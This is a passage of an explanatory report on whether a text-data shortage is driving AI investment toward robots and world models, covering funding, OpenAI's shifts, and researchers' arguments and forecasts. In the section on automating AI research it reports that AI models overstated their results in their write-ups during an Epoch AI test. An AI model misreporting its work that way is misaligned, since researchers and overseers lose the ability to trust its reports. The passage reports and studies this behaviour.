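The sums in the table measure different things. The price of Cursor goes to its owners and does not directly pay for research. Nearly all of Anthropic's commitments are for computing and infrastructure, which can serve customers or train any kind of model, including one that controls robots. Venture figures also leave out what established companies spend on robots from their own revenue. For example, F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026) notes that Tesla is converting production lines in Fremont to build its Optimus humanoid and aims to make a million a year.

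Revenue is an obvious reason for the difference. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter alone was $17 billion, while the International Federation of Robotics puts the world market for industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion a year. Over 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. A company with demand growing that fast has good reason to put scarce computing power into text and code, however much video is available.

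### OpenAI's changes of direction

A shortage of data has already led OpenAI to shift effort away from robots once. The company closed its first robotics team in 2020, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later cited limited robot data and a more efficient route to human-like AI, according to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI then concentrated on training large models on text, which led to ChatGPT.

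OpenAI formed a new robotics team in 2024. In March 2026 it decided to close Sora, its app for generating videos. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power when all the leading developers were short of it. Downloads had also fallen 45% by January. According to Tech Brew, OpenAI was narrowing its focus to business customers and coding because of competition from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI continued to work on video as research, and Sora's researchers moved to simulating the physical world for robotics.

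OpenAI's robotics effort grew for a while. Huxiu's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026) counted 27 robotics openings on OpenAI's website in September, up from 11 in May. The jobs included designing gears, managing suppliers and running a site where real robots would continuously produce training data. The shortage of such data was a reason for OpenAI to spend more on robots.

By mid-November OpenAI had disbanded the separate team, moving the researchers to its main research group and the hardware and applied staff to its product division. The company told Shao that its researchers had begun the year expecting to build robot AI on models like Sora, but had since found that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. It said the change would speed up its robot work, and it still plans to show a humanoid in 2027. Shao also notes that OpenAI was under pressure to cut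 costs after a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter.

UA.News' *OpenAI disbands standalone robotics team* reports that an agent based on Astra clearly beat the best specialized robot models in an NVIDIA simulation, which supports OpenAI's view of general models. But large models are slow and need a constant network connection, so some robots may still need smaller models of their own. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 succeeded in only 10% of attempts at a puzzle task that required precise contact and control of force.

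### Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese companies

Google DeepMind develops the Gemini chatbot, the Genie 3 world model and the Gemini Robotics models. F-Prime also lists DeepMind as a partner for the Apollo humanoid and as one of two organizations due to receive Atlas humanoids in 2026. Google has the largest web index and owns YouTube, so it probably has better access to text than most competitors. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its interest in robots.

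Anthropic has concentrated more on text and code, and its published robot results come from Claude Fable 5.2, a general model. Meta lost LeCun, its best-known advocate of world models, but Tong and colleagues there still study training on video. Unusually, they explicitly cite the limited supply of text as a reason for this work.

Several Chinese companies are expanding in both language models and multimodal or embodied AI. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen language models, and Tencent each released a world model in April 2026, in the same two weeks that NVIDIA released one. Xiaomi released both MiMo-V2.5 and a robot model in 2026. Investors are also still funding companies that specialize in language models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and the French company Mistral AI each raised $3.5 billion in the third quarter, according to udn's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源*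 (2026).

### The market for physical data

Robot developers have to pay people to create much of their training data. The delivery company DoorDash pays its gig workers to film themselves folding laundry or washing dishes, and aims to sell the footage to robotics firms. Scale AI, which supplies data to language-model developers, has entered the same market. Davison reports in *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* that it collected over 100,000 hours of robot data in less than a year. People steer some of its robots, and other robots collect data on their own, in homes, businesses and worksites. Scale AI then labels each recording with the goal, the sequence of steps and any point where the attempt failed.

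Paying people for filmed chores is cheap compared with what language-model developers spend. At $25 an hour, a million hours of labour would cost $25 million, not counting cameras, processing and quality checks. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion in one year on training environments for language models. That would cover wages for 40 million hours of filming, four times the 10 million hours that Dyna Robotics hopes to reach.

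Physical data can cost less than programming tasks even if developers value it just as much, because almost anyone can film themselves doing laundry, while a difficult programming task needs an expert to write it. The lower price suggests that wages are not what limits the largest video collections to about a million hours. Physical Intelligence raised $600 million in a single round in November 2025, enough to pay for 24 million hours of filming. Organizing that much work is probably harder than paying for it, and companies may also doubt that the extra hours would improve their robots enough.

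Robot recordings could become much cheaper once robots do useful work. Karl Pertsch, who helped assemble a large shared robot dataset, told Davison that working robots would collect data while earning money, and that the earnings would subsidize the cost of collection. Companies already using many robots would then have an advantage over those that buy their data.

When a language-model developer buys coding and office tasks because web text is limited, the shortage increases its spending on text and code.

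### Other reasons to invest in robots

The size of the market is a common argument for robotics. Ken Goldberg told Business Insider that robotics companies are pursuing the whole market for physical labour, while software is mostly limited to work on screens. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has described robotics as the technology industry's first chance to enter industries worth $50 trillion. The market would be just as large if there were unlimited text for training AI. It also existed long before 2025, so its size alone can't explain why funding doubled that year.

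Better pretrained models could explain the timing. Robot developers can now build on models that other companies paid to train, which lowers the cost of entry and makes general-purpose robots look more achievable. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI probably sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this explanation, money moved into robots because language and vision models improved, rather than because progress in language reached a limit, as in the shift claim.

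Construction robotics companies raised about $1.6 billion between January and 29 October 2026, compared with $389 million in all of 2025. Crunchbase links the increase to builders' trouble finding workers. Bedrock Robotics alone raised $870 million of the 2026 total, so the increase may reflect confidence in one company as much as conditions across the industry.

The effect of national policy is clearest in defence, where governments are the main customers. Their demand for drones and autonomous ships depends on military needs and has little to do with web text. The effect of cheaper hardware is harder to measure. China shipped about 85% to 90% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, according to Barclays researchers cited by a Mint columnist, who credits the country's strength in manufacturing. But those figures do not show how far prices have fallen or whether lower prices attracted investors.

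Competition among chatbot companies also encourages new companies to work on other kinds of AI. AMI Labs' $1.03 billion is about 1.5% of what Anthropic has committed to spend in the next 12 months, so AMI Labs could not compete on computing power. No company dominates world models yet, and more of the developers share their models openly than in chatbots. Investors still fund challengers in language, such as Moonshot AI and Mistral, but both companies are already well established.

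### Separating these causes from a text shortage

The most direct evidence would be the leading developers' internal figures on how they divide pretraining compute between text and video. If a text shortage were causing a shift toward video, video's share should rise when a company has trained on its good text several times and more repetition stops helping. The companies' explanations from that time would be more reliable than what they later tell investors.

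If a court barred one developer from using a large part of its training text, and that developer then moved compute to video while its competitors didn't, the text shortage would be the likely cause. If labour shortages were driving investment in robots, it should grow fastest in industries and countries that lack workers. If better models were the cause, funding should follow successful robot demonstrations. If falling hardware prices were the cause, investment should also rise in robots that use little AI.

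A text shortage should affect the developers of the largest language models most, because their models need the most text. So far, new companies have been more willing than these developers to specialize in world models and robots, and OpenAI has closed its video app to focus on coding and business customers. That pattern fits competition in the chatbot market better than a shortage of text.

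## What researchers argue and forecast

The best-known researchers who expect physical understanding to come next argue that language models lack an important ability that more text wouldn't supply. They rarely base their forecast on a shortage of text. People at language-model companies have reason to expect text and code to stay ahead, because computers can check the work and better code speeds up AI research. Some roboticists doubt that data alone will produce general-purpose robots soon. Most of these people work for or founded a company that would benefit if others agreed with them.

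### LeCun on prediction and planning

In a lecture in April 2026, Yann LeCun called current AI systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He argued that an agent should predict the results of its actions before it acts, and that almost none can (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). An agent with a world model could compare the likely results of several plans and choose the best. Tong and colleagues used this method to plan routes.

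LeCun doesn't think the model should predict video pixel by pixel. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble that he had spent ten years failing with that approach. If you let go of a pen balanced on your hand, you know that it will fall but not in which direction, so a model can't learn to draw the exact result. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts each observation into a list of numbers and predicts the numbers for the next one. The list can leave out unpredictable details. Training also has to keep the lists different from one another, because otherwise the model could predict perfectly by giving every scene the same list, which would be useless.

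Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, gave this design some support. After training on over a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new surroundings, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. But DreamZero, which generates full video, beat VLAs on tasks it had never practised, so predicting pixels has worked better than LeCun's argument implies.

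LeCun also argues that real reasoning is a search through possible actions, and that a language model's written reasoning is a very inefficient substitute. Written reasoning has still been enough to prove famous conjectures. He makes an exception for mathematics and code, where he thinks manipulating symbols is most of the reasoning. AI is improving fastest in those areas, so the largest gains could stay in text and code even if he is right about the physical world.

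His argument is more convincing where mistakes are hard to undo. A coding agent doesn't need to predict whether a program will work, because it can run the program and reverse the change, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass. LeCun chairs AMI Labs, which Gamble's investment fund backs.

### Li on spatial intelligence

Fei-Fei Li calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" in her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*. She argues that they lack spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in space that people use to park a car or catch a set of keys. She wants world models that generate consistent surroundings, accept many kinds of input and predict what an action will change. Others use the term "world model" differently, and Li has called it one of the most overloaded in AI, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

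She wrote that leading multimodal models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at rotating objects, and that they can't navigate mazes. Earlier that year, Veo 3 had solved most small mazes within ten attempts, so her claim about mazes was too strong. Her claim about rotation was better supported, because Veo 3 did worse than chance on rotation tasks.

Li argues that images and video are abundant, but developers don't yet have a training task for them as simple and general as next-token prediction. She says robot data is scarce and expects world models to help by generating simulated environments where robots can practise. Those environments would make the training data more varied but wouldn't supply the missing data on force.

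In June 2026 Fei-Fei Li's company, World Labs, published *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them*, which describes video generators as beautiful but too unreliable to train a robot, and simulation as the most consequential kind of world model. DreamZero is a partial counterexample because NVIDIA built it on a video generator. However, its failures usually began with a wrong video, which supports the claim that video generators are unreliable. World Labs also has a commercial interest in simulation. In July it bought SceniX, a robotics start-up, and Li, Li and Casado (2026) discuss the purchase in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*.

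Li expects creative tools to come first, followed by robotics, a "mid-term horizon", and then scientific uses, but gives no dates. Language models have since solved open problems in mathematics and the physics of black holes, so at least some scientific advances did not require spatial intelligence.

### Sutskever on the end of pretraining

Ilya Sutskever told a conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," according to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He said computing power keeps growing, but there is only one internet. The Decoder reports that he called this limit "peak data" and compared data to fossil fuels.

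This argument does not itself imply a shift to robots. In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that developers could turn to a different kind of pretraining, reinforcement learning or something else. He thinks AI has returned to an "age of research", in which new ideas matter more than size. He believes a hundred times as much computing power would make a difference but would not transform everything.

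Sutskever considers the most basic problem to be that models generalize much worse than people. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and a person to a student who does well after 100 hours and goes on to a better career. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have prepared people to see and move, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He infers that people have a better way of learning.

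If developers found that method, they would need less data for everything. Robotics might gain most because its data is scarcest, but the gain would come from a better method, not from a lack of text. Sutskever told Patel that training a robot in the real world to pick up new skills as quickly as a person "seems very out of reach".

Developments since Sutskever's 2024 talk fit his account fairly well. Disclosed training sets have grown little since April 2025, while reinforcement learning has helped models improve faster. But he gave no date for when pretraining "will end", and developers still pretrain every leading model. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, far less than its largest competitors, so it would benefit if ideas came to matter more than computing power.

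### Automating AI research first

The leading language-model companies want to automate AI research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. Much of that research is programming, which models can practise with automatic checks, and each better model helps build the next. This would keep text and code ahead of multimodal and embodied tasks for longer. Learning from experience, which Silver and Sutton forecast, also favours fields where AI can easily make many attempts.

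Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 455* that AI can already automate a major part of AI research and development. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells the coding models he describes, but OpenAI's records also show heavy use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours had doubled since March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In separate questions, the median researcher said they would trade 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents for three months.

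Agents contributed much less to the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of those researchers had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas in their own work. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

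Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after thousands of dollars of experiments, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. The test covered only one technique, and an AI could speed up research a great deal without matching it.

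AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result. Agents completed the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both resulting papers.

Suppose programming takes 60% of the time in a research project, and choosing ideas and waiting for results take the other 40%. Agents that make the programming ten times faster would cut the total time to 46% of the original, so research would go about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant programming would make it only 2.5 times as fast. Speeding research up further would require agents with better judgement or experiments that finish sooner.

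Physical experiments are especially hard to speed up, which is a good reason to expect robotics to advance later than text and code. AI as Normal Technology lists the need for real-world data among the obstacles that could remain even if agents became good at open-ended research. Progress in code can still help robots, as OpenAI found when GPT-6 Astra controlled robots directly.

### Goldberg on the number of ways a hand can move

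Ken Goldberg explained on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, why movement might need far more data than language. An object has six degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, with three for position and three for orientation. A hand with fingers has about 20. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the degrees of freedom, so a hand with 20 joints that each had just ten positions could take 10^20 shapes. A sentence, by contrast, is a one-dimensional string drawn from about 20,000 commonly used words. Goldberg concludes that robots need "vast, unimaginable quantities of examples" to match what language models have done.

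The count alone doesn't prove this. Five words from that vocabulary can be strung together in 3.2 × 10^21 ways, more than the number of hand shapes. Movement is also a sequence, with more options at each step, but most of those options are as useless as a random string of words. A model has to find the patterns in useful movements, which takes far fewer examples than covering every combination.

EgoScale is a good test of whether robots can learn despite a vast number of possible hand shapes, because its robot hands had 22 controllable joints. If each joint had ten positions, a hand could form 10^22 shapes. Its 20,854 hours of human video would contain only about 2 billion frames at 30 frames a second, yet the robots averaged 0.71 on tasks that needed fine finger control. Precision may be a greater difficulty than the number of shapes, because a tiny error is more likely to ruin a movement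 than one odd word is to ruin a paragraph.

### Data and conventional engineering

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disputes only how soon. To get there faster, he recommends combining such learning with "good old-fashioned engineering", in which separate modules do calculations that engineers fully understand. One module might work out the joint angles that bring a gripper to an object, and another might plan a path that avoids collisions. Engineers can test and repair each module separately. A robot built this way can perform well enough to sell, then collect data while it does useful work.

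Goldberg's company Ambi Robotics uses this approach. Its recordings average about seven seconds per package, and its machines drop a package a few times an hour. At three drops an hour, the failure rate would be about 0.6%. In April 2026 Generalist AI reported a 1% failure rate for GEN-1 on several tasks, so learned models are approaching that level in their developers' tests. Another of Goldberg's premises, stated in August 2025, was that motion estimated from video was too noisy for robot learning, but several experiments in 2026 used such estimates and improved robots substantially.

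Other roboticists debated the question at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, and Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Science Robotics* as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus argued for relying on data, saying that equations cannot capture jobs such as folding laundry in an ordinary home. Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes without anyone programming it to.

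Leslie Kaelbling replied that without mathematical models, engineers may build systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Aude Billard said that real-world data is scarce and physical tasks are endlessly varied. Frank Park argued that the physics of motion and force can guide which data to collect. Animesh Garg favoured combining data with physics-based models, because robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that such models could anticipate.

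Results since then support both sides. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task, a result Rus and Tedrake might have hoped for. Cowling's robot arm achieved the lowest prediction error by learning to stay still, the kind of hidden failure that worried Kaelbling. The two sides also agreed on much. Tedrake said that robots need data on force and touch, which is close to Brooks's view, and that robotics will probably need models as well as data. He added that solving robotics "may take decades".

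In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist who used to favour planning and separate modules now favours learning from data, because cheap robot arms and handheld grippers let many more people collect demonstrations. The roboticist forecasts that data will solve robotics "eventually", as Goldberg also believes.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers pass intelligence tests than to make them see and move like a one-year-old, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Goldberg only partly accepts this and puts more weight on degrees of freedom.

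One problem with using Moravec's paradox to predict progress is that people remember the examples that fit it, such as chess, which is hard for people but easy for computers, and laundry, which is the reverse. They rarely mention tasks that are easy for both, such as sorting a list of names, or hard for both, such as running a company.

The evolutionary explanation also gets the order of some advances wrong. Sight is far older than writing, yet software matched people at labelling photographs around 2015, years before it could write a good essay. Robots also became good at walking before they became good at using tools, although walking is the older skill. The availability of data and easy practice explains this order better, because the web was full of photographs and simulators model a robot's legs better than they model a wet glass. The paradox is still a useful warning that a model's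 high exam score is weak evidence of manual skill.

### A survey with separate dates

In 2016 Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would have a 50% chance of doing particular tasks. They received 352 responses, from 21% of the people they contacted, and published the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The median answers for some tasks were:

| Task | Median forecast |
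|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 2022 |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | 2026 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 |
| Work as a surgeon | 2053 |

The respondents expected AI to handle laundry 28 years before the Putnam mathematics competition, but AI reached the Putnam milestone first. In November 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, where the best human score was 90. That same month, Physical Intelligence still allowed its robot 200 seconds to fold a T-shirt. The essay forecast was closer, about three years too late.

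*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later survey of 2,778 researchers, found that forecasts depended on how the question was worded. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116, a much later date even though occupations are made up of tasks. Neither question separated cognitive from physical work.

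### Forecasts by individuals

In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun predicted that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. This shows that text contains more everyday physics than he expected, though not that chatbots could perform physical tasks such as moving the table. Cotra's forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete also proved too cautious within about two months.

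Other forecasts have yet to come due. In an interview that The Robot Report republished, UC Berkeley News asked Goldberg about predictions, including Elon Musk's, that robots would soon outperform surgeons:

| Person | Forecast | Due | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2025 | Robots outperform human surgeons within five years | 2030 | Tesla is building a humanoid |
| Goldberg, September 2025 | No humanoid surgeons or butlers within two, five or even ten years | 2027 to 2035 | Co-founded two robotics companies |
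| LeCun, April 2026 | At best, AI is on a good path to human-level intelligence within five years, but not there yet | 2031 | Chairs AMI Labs |

Musk and Goldberg directly contradict each other about surgery, and one of them will be wrong by the end of 2030.
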